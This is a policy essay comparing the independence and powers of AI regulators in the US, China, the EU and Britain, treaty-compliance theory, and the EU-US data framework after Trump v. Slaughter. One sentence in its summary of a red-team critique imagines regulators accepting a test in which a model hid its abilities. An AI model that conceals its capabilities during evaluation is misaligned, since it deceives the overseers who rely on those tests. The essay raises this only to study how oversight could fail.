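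Since October the most senior official on AI has been Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Reuters, his task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. That gives him a reason to hesitate before delaying an American model while Chinese developers catch up, though he may well take safety seriously, if only because a disaster would set American companies back.

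### The September accord and the plan for an industry body

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls include monitoring what a model can do and making sure it does not hack other systems. Several companies were already doing some of this.

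Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. In November the Associated Press found that his administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

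In theory, the FTC could enforce such promises. It can sue companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise to hire an auditor might count as deception. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. After *Slaughter*, he could also dismiss any FTC commissioner who brought a case he disliked.

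The accord says these steps could later become law. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a more ambitious plan for a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers pay for and run their own supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan and that Bessent was involved.

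The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the funding with that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost much of the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board, though even they can come to favour the industry. The article recommends that companies not fund the writing of the safety standards. It also recommends guaranteed access to models, since companies now grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.

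An industry body would at least pay well enough to attract people who understand the models, but it would probably not be independent of the White House either. FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the kind of commission whose members the president can dismiss at will under *Slaughter*. If an AI body copied that arrangement, the companies would fund it and the president would control its supervisor. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry body as a judge of international standards, and rival governments would presumably be even less willing.

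### China's Cyberspace Administration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's lead regulator of AI services for the public. A 2018 notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, lists the CAC and the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as one institution with two names, and places it directly under the Party's Central Committee. Xi Jinping chairs the commission. The Party leadership chooses the head of the CAC. Lu Wei, Xu Lin and Zhuang Rongwen, who ran it in turn from 2013, were each also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

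The CAC therefore has no independence from the Chinese leadership and does not claim any. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires cybersecurity work to uphold the Party's leadership. The agency's closeness to the leadership gives it power over companies when the leadership backs it. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) over its handling of data, a year after Didi listed its shares in New York.

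The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which it issued in 2023 with six other bodies. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Under Article 19, officials can inspect the service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms. Article 21 allows officials to suspend a service in serious cases. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing process. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

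On paper, China has a working system of checks before release, which the United States lacks. But its questions deal far more with political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms than with whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The Measures also exempt research and development on models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a very powerful model for its own use, or for the army, without being subject to them. A treaty with a compute threshold for training would need rules that the CAC does not currently apply.

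Recent enforcement follows the same pattern. The CAC reported that in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2025, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. That is a lot of enforcement by European or American standards. But there seems to be no public case of the CAC punishing a leading developer over dangerous capabilities.

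Among the agencies that issued the Measures with the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also promote Chinese AI. Article 3 of the Measures gives development and security equal weight, and the amended Cybersecurity Law covers state support for AI research and computing power in the same article as the monitoring of AI risks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that such rules have done little to protect the public and mainly signal support for growth. Her view can be reconciled with the Didi fine if the CAC is strict about what China's leaders fear and lenient about what they want to encourage.

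Local governments add another conflict. Provincial cyberspace offices screen filings before they go to Beijing, and they answer both to the CAC and to provincial Party committees, which want successful companies. In 2025 Zhipu, a leading AI developer, raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, so some cities now profit directly if a developer does well. Chinese pollution control has long suffered from a similar clash between local growth and central rules. The danger may be smaller with frontier models, because only a few companies build them and Beijing can watch those itself.

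The leadership's wishes may be changing. In August 2026 China was considering restrictions on its own top models, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. If China adopts them, the CAC could probably apply them quickly to new models. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no regulator can recall the copies.

### The European Union's two levels

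The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The European Commission created it in 2024 as part of its department for digital policy, and the Commission appoints its director, pays its staff and can overrule it. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may not take instructions from any national government. The office is therefore well protected from pressure by national governments, but not from pressure by the commissioners, who are politicians.

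In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google in a competition case over its advertising business when, according to press reports, the trade commissioner objected, with a trade deal with the United States at stake. The objection held up the fine, but the Commission imposed it a few days later, at €2.95 billion. The Commission would also handle a decision on an American frontier model.

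The AI Act gives the office considerable powers. The office can demand documents, test models itself, obtain access to source code, and hire outside experts. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the treaty threshold imagined earlier, counts in principle as posing systemic risk and comes under stricter rules. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangerous models but cannot force the Commission to act.

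It is still uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers. It gained the right to fine model providers only in August 2026 and does not appear to have announced a fine under those rules by early December, which is unsurprising after four months. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, compared with about 40 in its safety unit, but other units promote European AI, and the Commission is raising money for very large computing centres. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It is therefore trying to attract the developers it would punish, and it can propose weakening the law it enforces.

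National authorities apply most of the AI Act's remaining rules, for example those on software that sorts job applications. Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and to have enough money and qualified staff. EU data protection law requires more independence than this, and governments have taken advantage of the looser standard. Italy gave its main supervisory role to the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister, and Spain created an agency attached to its digital ministry. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. This matters less for a treaty on frontier models, because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The Act exempts military models, so neither the AI Office nor the national authorities would cover them.

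### The authorities compared

Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it has a similar legal position to the American centre but much more money. It belongs to the science ministry, tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to stop a release. Ministers can redirect it, as they did in February 2025 when they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Its researchers may still be as able as any government's to tell whether a model is dangerous, but they would need somebody else to act on their findings.

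| | US testing centre (CAISSI) | Cyberspace Administration of China | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints and dismisses its head?** | The administration; no permanent head in November 2026 | The Party leadership | The European Commission | The science ministry |
| **Who can instruct it?** | The Commerce Secretary and, increasingly, the White House | The Party leadership, through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs | The Commission, but no national government | Ministers |
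| **Who funds it?** | The federal government, with $10 million a year | The Chinese state | The EU budget | The British government, with about eight times the US centre's budget |
| **What can it compel?** | Nothing itself; the Commerce Department can impose export controls | Security assessments, inspections and suspension of public services | Documents and access to models; the Commission can order withdrawal and impose fines | Nothing |
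| **Does it also promote the industry?** | Yes; innovation is part of its name and American leadership is White House policy | Partly; the ministries it works with do so openly | Yes, through other units of the same office | Its parent ministry does |

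## When does a regulator's dependence defeat a treaty?

A regulator's dependence defeats a treaty when whoever controls the regulator wants to break the rules and nobody else can both detect and penalize the violation. Control over the regulator can help a government that wants its companies to comply, because ministers can overrule local officials and back the agency against a powerful firm. But a government that wants to cheat can use that control to hide what it is doing.

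### The critique of *A Narrow Path*

China's political system is a difficult case for any treaty that relies on independent regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, would let national regulators shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and even dissolve companies and auction their assets. The regulators would also have "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a red-team exercise that deliberately looks for ways the plan could fail, considers this independence unrealistic in China.

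It expects the central government, local governments and companies all to put pressure on Chinese regulators. In one scenario, China signs the treaty and the regulators follow it at first. Then, to please a developer and its friends in local government, they overlook an understated training run or accept a test in which a model hid its abilities. Each concession is small, but eventually a company is close to building superintelligence and the regulator either doesn't know or is complicit.

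Local protection could have the same result even if the regulator in Beijing were honest and capable. Local officials' careers depend on growth and investment, so a city that regards an AI company as its champion might delay inspections or filter the information it sends to Beijing. The critique compares this with China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

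Companies might also evade the rules without any official's help. In the critique's example, a developer trains several models below the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merges them into a far more capable one. This is technically doubtful, since merging separately trained models doesn't usually come close to matching the ability of one large model. A company could more plausibly spread a single training run over several data centres, so that no site's records showed the total compute. An American regulator would have the same problem. The critique suggests that Chinese companies are especially likely to take such risks. Its example is Pinduoduo, a retailer whose app exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, but one retailer's conduct is weak evidence about AI developers.

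The remaining danger is that the state changes its mind. While China needs foreign chips and markets, it could lose both by breaking the treaty. Once it can make advanced chips at scale, it has less to lose, and according to the critique, the United States is already in that position. The critique's precedents include North Korea, which stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop weapons, and the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority. But North Korea had been breaking its treaty in secret, whereas the United States gave six months' notice, as the ABM Treaty allowed. A good regulator might expose secret violations, but it can't stop a government from leaving a treaty that allows withdrawal.

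The critique concludes that treaty drafters should stop assuming regulators are independent and ask instead for competence, transparency and outside oversight. Its model is China's civil nuclear sector, where agencies inside Party-led ministries work alongside international inspectors. It suggests that a treaty body could offer local authorities equipment, training and standard procedures, partly as a polite way to observe them. Party committees inside companies could press for compliance if the Party wanted it.

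So a treaty partner would need to ask whether the agency's engineers can read a training log and whether an outsider can check their answer, and worry less about who can dismiss the director. That seems sensible for the United States too, since after *Trump v. Slaughter* it can't promise a regulator with secure tenure and enforcement powers. But competence helps only if the government wants the treaty kept. Skilled officials who answer to a cheating government know which records an inspector will ask for and can prepare them in advance. Catching violations by the government itself would therefore depend almost entirely on outside checks.

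### Ant Group and the electricity regulator

The critique's two main examples of regulators without independence are real, but neither supports its argument in quite the way it suggests.

In autumn 2020 Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for around $37 billion, the largest such sale ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese bankers of a "pawnshop mentality". MERICS's *China’s fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics* recounts that regulators then withdrew their approval. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* came two days before trading was due to start. It cited a meeting between regulators and Ant's controller and top executives, whom the regulators had summoned, and a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology. According to NDTV,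 the Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale.

The critique uses the Ant case to illustrate regulatory capture, but it was closer to the opposite, because political leaders took away an approval the company already had. The case is good evidence that Chinese financial regulators can't resist the leadership. It also suggests that the leadership can stop one of the country's most powerful companies within days, which a treaty partner might welcome. There were reasonable grounds for intervening, since Ant arranged a huge volume of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether that risk or Ma's speech was decisive, and they have the same difficulty judging the motive for the American order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

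The electricity case fits the critique less well. China created the State Electricity Regulatory Commission in 2002 to oversee power generation, transmission and distribution. *Transforming China's Electricity Sector* (Lin and Purra) calls it the country's first independent regulator in a strategic industry. But the state planning agency kept control over prices, and the state held controlling shares in the grid and generating companies. *Regulating China's Power Sector* (Tsai, 2014) describes the result as an independent regulator without autonomy. In 2013 the government merged the commission into an energy office under the planning agency.

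China's nominally independent electricity commission failed, which fits the critique, but Lin and Purra still conclude that the country needs an independent electricity regulator, this time with the rank of a ministry. The commission had failed to deliver the leadership's own priorities, including a working market, secure supplies and cleaner energy, because ministries and state companies defended their interests against it. After it closed, Beijing had even less control over the reform. An AI regulator could face the same problem. China's leaders might sincerely want a treaty to work and still leave the regulator too junior to stand up to the industry ministry or a state-backed developer.

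### When control from the centre helps

Chinese competition policy is a more encouraging example of central control. In 2018 the government moved antitrust work from three agencies into one, the State Administration for Market Regulation. In 2021 that agency fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. The agency wasn't independent of the leadership, but it had clear authority and political backing. But responsibility for the working conditions of delivery riders and drivers stayed divided among several bodies, and signals from the leadership led to little enforcement.

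Even when leaders want compliance, poor information can weaken central control, because subordinates who depend on the leaders have reasons to send them good news. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) attributes the sharp swings in China's regulation of internet companies to this combination of concentrated power and poor information. Such swings would be a serious problem for a treaty on frontier models, since a later crackdown can't recall an open-weight model released while enforcement was lax.

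Dependence on industry is a different problem, because a company can then break the rules against its government's wishes. Suppose the regulator's engineers all hope to work for the largest developer, and the agency accepts that developer's account of how heavily it used its chips. A minister who wants the treaty kept can replace the director or send in a second team. More independence from politicians would make this failure harder to correct, because if the law protects the director from ministers, the government may have to wait for the director's term to end.

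If the government itself wants to cheat, a regulator's formal independence may not help, because the government can go around the agency. From 1978, American intelligence agencies needed warrants from a special court for certain kinds of wiretapping. The court's members are federal judges with life tenure, which is about as much legal protection as the American system offers. In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without those warrants. The government told the presiding judge a few months later, but most of the other judges learned about the programme only after the New York Times exposed it in December 2005. The administration argued that the president had the power to do this, but a treaty partner would care more about the four years of secrecy. A government could bypass a civilian AI regulator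 even more easily if it trained its model in a military data centre.

Even if a domestic reviewer is honest, the other side may also be unable to check its decisions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration was developing a space-based missile defence, but the ABM Treaty prohibited tests of such a system's "components". The Defense Department created a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile programme, to review each test. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the unit applied its rules conscientiously and usually decided that the items tested couldn't work as components, because of power limits or other design features that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. But the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

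### Why governments keep their treaties

Scholars disagree about how often governments cheat on treaties. Chayes and Chayes assume that governments tend to comply, though they admit that nobody can prove or disprove this statistically. Governments mostly choose treaties that suit them, and once a treaty is in force, officials follow its rules as a matter of routine. Anyone who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who would find it easier to comply. Chayes and Chayes think most breaches come from vague treaty wording, weak administration, or the time it takes to change an economy.

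The problem of administrative capacity applies directly to AI. A treaty about private companies requires a government to build a whole system of domestic regulation, which even rich countries struggle to do, whereas a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests requires it only to control its own conduct. Iraq, for example, bought supplies for its secret nuclear programme from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries supposedly had the will and the ability to control such exports. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help.

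If most violations are like these, they should be managed with clearer rules, funding, training and consultation. A dependent regulator might then work well, because it would apply the treaty as part of its job and no minister would bother to interfere.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is usually high but think this may be misleading. They draw a comparison with a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time but may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties that require little of them, so their compliance with those treaties doesn't show that they would keep a demanding one without the threat of punishment.

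A treaty's "depth of cooperation" measures how demanding it is by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model of two countries with high tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. To deter a violation, the punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation would benefit it, so a punishment that merely matches the harm to others may be too small.

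The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships in the 1920s and 1930s, but Japan deliberately and systematically broke it, often in secret. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, though two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit for converted ships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about. More training for Japanese officials would not have stopped the cheating, because the navy knew the rules.

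The two accounts suit different AI treaties. If a treaty required only tests that the leading developers already run, regulators would mostly need guidance and staff, and their dependence on ministers would rarely matter. A 20-year moratorium would be extremely deep, because a government or company that broke it might gain a decisive commercial or military lead. Downs and colleagues probably have the better argument for such a treaty. But their evidence is limited, because they can't measure temptation directly and there are few deep treaties to study.

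Some of the punishment might come from a government's own citizens. Dai (2005) argues in *Why Comply?* that a government's decision to comply reflects how much electoral influence the groups that care about a treaty have and how well informed they are. A regulator that can't punish anybody can still inform those groups by publishing what it finds. The American testing centre's silence since the summer of 2026 is therefore more worrying than its lack of legal powers alone would suggest.

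But voters can also push against compliance. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international relations, notes in discussing a paper by Stephen Chaudoin that those who stand to lose from compliance also have a say. Dai's later paper, *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006), includes these competing groups and finds that democracy helps compliance only under some conditions. *Democratic differences* (Rickard, 2010) likewise reports that democracies vary a lot in how well they keep trade rules. With frontier AI, developers and their investors would feel the cost of a strict treaty immediately, while its benefits would be spread thinly over the world's population.

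This mechanism is presumably weaker in China. An article in Lawfare contrasts American AI policy, which courts, journalists and civil society help shape, with a Chinese state that suppresses dissent. Public anger can still reach China's leaders, but Zhang's account suggests that it has to be loud, and few people are likely to get angry about an understated training run that no newspaper has reported.

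### Independence as a commitment

Another argument for independent regulators comes from economics. Governments are often tempted to break a promise once others have relied on it. A government might promise a telephone company fair prices, then force prices down after the company has laid its cables. Investors who expect this will stay away. The government can make its promise more believable by letting an agency it can't easily control set the prices. Partly for this reason, such agencies spread quickly. According to Competition Policy International, the number of independent telecom regulators rose from 14 in 1990 to 148 in 2007.

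A treaty partner is in a similar position to the investor. It may hold back its own developers only if it expects the other country's regulator to keep enforcing the rules after the next election. But unlike a telephone company, which can see the price it is allowed to charge, a foreign government can't see how a regulator handled a training log. The commitment also lasts only as long as the government leaves the agency alone. China's electricity commission, for example, existed for about a decade.

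Independence may not help much if the agency lacks expertise, or if it never has to explain its decisions and can treat companies leniently without anyone noticing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on the American-Chinese AI dialogue, argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". A treaty could address some of these problems by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, employ technical staff and undergo regular outside review. Those requirements would be useful even in countries that refuse to protect the agency's director from dismissal.

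### How much does a dependent regulator weaken deterrence?

A simple model can make the effect of dependence clearer. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company is considering a secret violation. The regulator detects it with probability *d* and, having detected it, acts with probability *r*. International inspectors detect it independently with probability *v*, and a penalty follows whenever they do. The company escapes only if the regulator and the inspectors both fail, so the probability of a penalty is:

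P = 1 − (1 − dr)(1 − v)

The treaty deters a company that weighs only expected gains and losses if P times the penalty is greater than the gain from the violation. Political dependence mainly lowers *r*, because the agency still detects violations but drops the cases. The table is for a hypothetical regulator that detects 80% of violations (*d* = 0.8) and a company that would gain $100 million from the violation.

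| | r | v | P | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator usually acts, with inspectors** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | $116 million |
| **Regulator seldom acts, with inspectors** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | $185 million |
| **Regulator seldom acts and obstructs inspectors** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | $323 million |
| **Regulator usually acts, no inspectors** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | $139 million |
| **Regulator seldom acts, no inspectors** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | $1.25 billion |

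A regulator that seldom acts raises the necessary penalty by about 60% if inspectors are in place, but makes it nine times as large if they are not. Inspectors are therefore most valuable where the regulator is most dependent, but they are also most likely to be obstructed there. If the regulator controls their access and halves their chance of detecting a violation, P falls from 0.54 to 0.31.

The results also depend on an automatic penalty whenever the inspectors find a violation. Suppose instead that the inspectors can only pass their findings to the national regulator, which acts on 10% of the violations it knows about. The regulator and inspectors together would detect 90% of violations, but the company would be penalized for only 9% of them, which is barely better than having no inspectors. The treaty's members could therefore spend heavily on verification and gain almost nothing from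 it if a dependent agency kept sole control over punishment.

The model treats the two chances of detection as independent, which is probably too optimistic, because a regulator and inspectors who rely on the same falsified logs will tend to miss the same violations. The model also gives each agency a single value of *r*, although the same agency might act on nine out of ten violations by companies and none by its own government.

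For a state-level violation, then, *r* is close to zero and P depends almost entirely on the inspectors. The regulator's penalties would also be weak. If it fined its own defence ministry, the money would only move from one government account to another, and ministers could cancel the fine or dismiss the official who imposed it. Courts and voters may punish a government in some countries, where the courts are independent, but usually only after the violation becomes public. Otherwise, other states have to impose the penalty, for example by restricting trade or access to chips. If obstruction had reduced the inspectors' chance of detection to 0.25, that penalty would have to be more than four times what the government hoped to gain to deter a violation. Other states might be unable to threaten a penalty that large if the government hoped for a decisive military lead.

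## What happens to an agreement when its regulator loses independence?

An agreement can survive its regulator's loss of independence if the other side would rather overlook the change than face the consequences of ending the agreement. One example is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data from the European Union to the United States. When the European Commission approved it in 2023, members of the Federal Trade Commission, the framework's main regulator, had legal protection from dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection in June 2026, but the framework was still in force in early December.

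The EU-US Data Privacy Framework combines a decision by the European Commission with a set of American commitments, including an executive order, a Justice Department regulation and letters from the agencies involved. It is not a treaty, and either side can withdraw its part without the other's consent. But the EU allows access to Europeans' data because it trusts an agency in another country to enforce the rules, and the parties to an AI treaty might also have to give up something valuable while relying on a foreign regulator.

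### How the framework works

EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data abroad unless the data stay protected there. The European Commission can allow transfers to a country by issuing an adequacy decision, which finds that the country protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) makes that finding only for American organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

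A company joins by certifying itself and publicly promising to follow privacy principles, such as using data only for compatible purposes and letting people correct errors. The US Commerce Department checks the paperwork and adds the company to a public list. The company must renew its certification every year, and it may verify its own compliance or hire an outside reviewer. Joining is voluntary, but the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception.

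The Commerce Department also makes spot checks, though these mostly test whether a privacy policy is easy to find and whether somebody answers complaints. They reveal little about what a company does with the data. If the department has credible evidence of a violation, it sends the company a questionnaire and refers the case to the FTC if the answers are unsatisfactory. The FTC can demand documents, obtain orders against the company and seek penalties if the company disobeys them.

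Complaints about American intelligence agencies go to a separate body, the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department despite its name. Its judges come from outside the government and serve fixed terms, and the Attorney General may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. They can examine classified material and issue binding decisions.

The EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to supervise data protection. The EU's Court of Justice has read this requirement strictly. In a 2010 case against Germany, it held that the mere risk of political influence over an authority's decisions was enough to undermine its independence. In 2014 it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The European Commission therefore wrote in its 2023 decision that an independent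 authority "should be in place" in the United States, and cited the limits on dismissing FTC members.

The European Commission was less strict about airlines, whose privacy practices the US Transportation Department supervises. The president could always dismiss the department's head at will, but the Commission pointed to the legal protection of the administrative judges who hear the department's cases. So even in 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework rested partly on a regulator whose leadership had no independence from the president.

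### Two earlier agreements

The framework had two predecessors, Safe Harbour (2000) and Privacy Shield (2016). The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner. Both rulings mainly concerned American surveillance and Europeans' lack of legal remedies, and the FTC was not decisive in either.

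The 2020 ruling is still relevant to the FTC because the judges also considered an American ombudsperson who handled surveillance complaints. They found that the ombudsperson was part of the State Department and that the European Commission had identified no particular safeguards against dismissal, which undermined the office's independence. An FTC commissioner is now in a similar position, although the FTC deals with companies and has no authority over spying.

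### From the dismissals to December 2026

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, while the law still protected them. The agency's actual independence was therefore in doubt more than a year before the Supreme Court removed its formal independence. Trump had already dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it without a quorum. The European Commission kept its adequacy decision in place.

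Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had by then asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It assessed American law as it stood when the European Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, so it did not consider anything that had happened under Trump. The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) describes this as a departure from earlier rulings, in which the Court of Justice looked at the situation at the time of the appeal. If judges consider only the situation on the day of approval, they can't respond when a regulator later loses its independence, and that task falls to the European Commission.

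Latombe appealed in October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds, two about the review court and two about intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data. None concerns the FTC. Appellants generally can't add new grounds later, so the Court of Justice could rule on the framework without deciding whether the FTC is independent enough. Schrems had called Latombe's original challenge "rather narrow", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

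Schrems's campaign group, noyb, reacted within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling on 29 June 2026. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems called for an orderly withdrawal of the adequacy decision, which by the group's count refers to the FTC 259 times. In a letter the next day, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), noyb asked for transition periods so that companies would not lose their legal basis overnight, as they had after the two earlier rulings. The group also announced that it planned to sue, though it called this a last resort.

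In July, the digital rights network EDRi and 36 other organisations and academics joined in, urging an immediate reassessment, according to EDRi's *When the facts change, adequacy must be reviewed* (2026). At the end of the month, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made a milder request. Its chair, Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asked the European Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected the framework, but did not call for suspension.

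The European Commission said after the ruling that it would analyse the implications, and in November it was still doing so. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that Louisa Klingvall, the responsible European official, described an "ongoing assessment" but expected no consequences for the framework. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in it. Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November, and apparently still had not by early December. Latombe's appeal was still pending.

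### Has the legal basis gone?

The group noyb argues that the two legal systems are now incompatible because EU treaty law requires independent supervisors and the US Constitution forbids them. In its view, fixing this would require either all EU members to agree to change their treaties or the US to amend or reinterpret its constitution, so a friendlier president would not be enough. The group adds that no other US body enforces privacy rules broadly enough to replace the FTC.

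Much depends on whether an independent authority is a condition of adequacy or only one consideration. The EU's data protection regulation lists it among the factors the European Commission must consider, and Talus calls it "one of the key elements". A defender could add that the test is essential equivalence, which allows a foreign country to protect data by different means if those means work in practice. An FTC that answers to the president but still pursues offenders might meet that test. However, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. The European Commission itself wrote that an independent authority should be in place, its description of the FTC is no longer true, and the Court of Justice has previously treated weak protection against dismissal as a serious flaw.

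The US government replies that nothing has changed in practice. At the conference Duball covered, Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, said the FTC remained "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. That addresses the agency's power, but the critics are questioning its independence. Greenstein also noted that a complaint passes through several stages before it reaches the FTC, including the company, an outside dispute body and arbitration. Those stages may well settle most individual complaints, but they do little about violations that nobody outside the company has noticed.

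The dispute over the review court is separate. noyb argues that if Congress can't create an independent body within the executive, a president can't do so by executive order either, particularly since any president can cancel the order. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, give three reasons to disagree:

- The Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president. It didn't stop the executive from restraining itself. In a 1974 case about the Watergate tapes, the court held that a Justice Department regulation binds the executive for as long as it remains in force.
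- The justices expressly left open whether judges of specialised tribunals outside the regular federal courts can keep their protection from removal.
- The review court's judges probably count as "inferior officers", lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. Earlier rulings allow such officials some protection, and *Slaughter* did not overturn them.

These arguments are convincing about current law, but less convincing about how long the protection will last. A president who wants control of the review court can have the regulation repealed. Christakis and colleagues reply that repeal would require a public, reasoned procedure, so the Europeans would at least know about it and could respond. Until the regulation was repealed, the government couldn't lawfully ignore its own rules.

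The argument that presidents may restrain themselves suggests a partial solution for AI. A president could perhaps issue an order promising not to dismiss the head of an AI regulator without cause. Treaty partners could make their commitments conditional on that order staying in force, as the EU has done with the rules on the review court. But a later president could revoke the order, and it is uncertain whether American courts would enforce such a promise for the head of a powerful agency.

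Christakis and colleagues take no position on the FTC, so the framework could fall even if they are entirely right. But they argue that the damage would be limited, because most companies already send data to the United States under standard contracts approved by the European Commission. Those contracts rely on European authorities and the parties' own duties, and the review court also protects data sent under them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) is more cautious, because companies that use such contracts must assess American law for themselves and have so far generally assumed that the FTC is independent.

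### Has enforcement changed?

Nobody has shown that the FTC enforces the framework any less than before, but a change would be hard to detect from the available numbers. According to the European Commission, the FTC brought around 22 cases under Privacy Shield, some of them against companies that had merely let their certification lapse while still advertising it. That is roughly five cases a year over Privacy Shield's four years. A comparable count for the current framework is hard to find. If cases had kept arriving at random at the old pace, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in the five months after the ruling.

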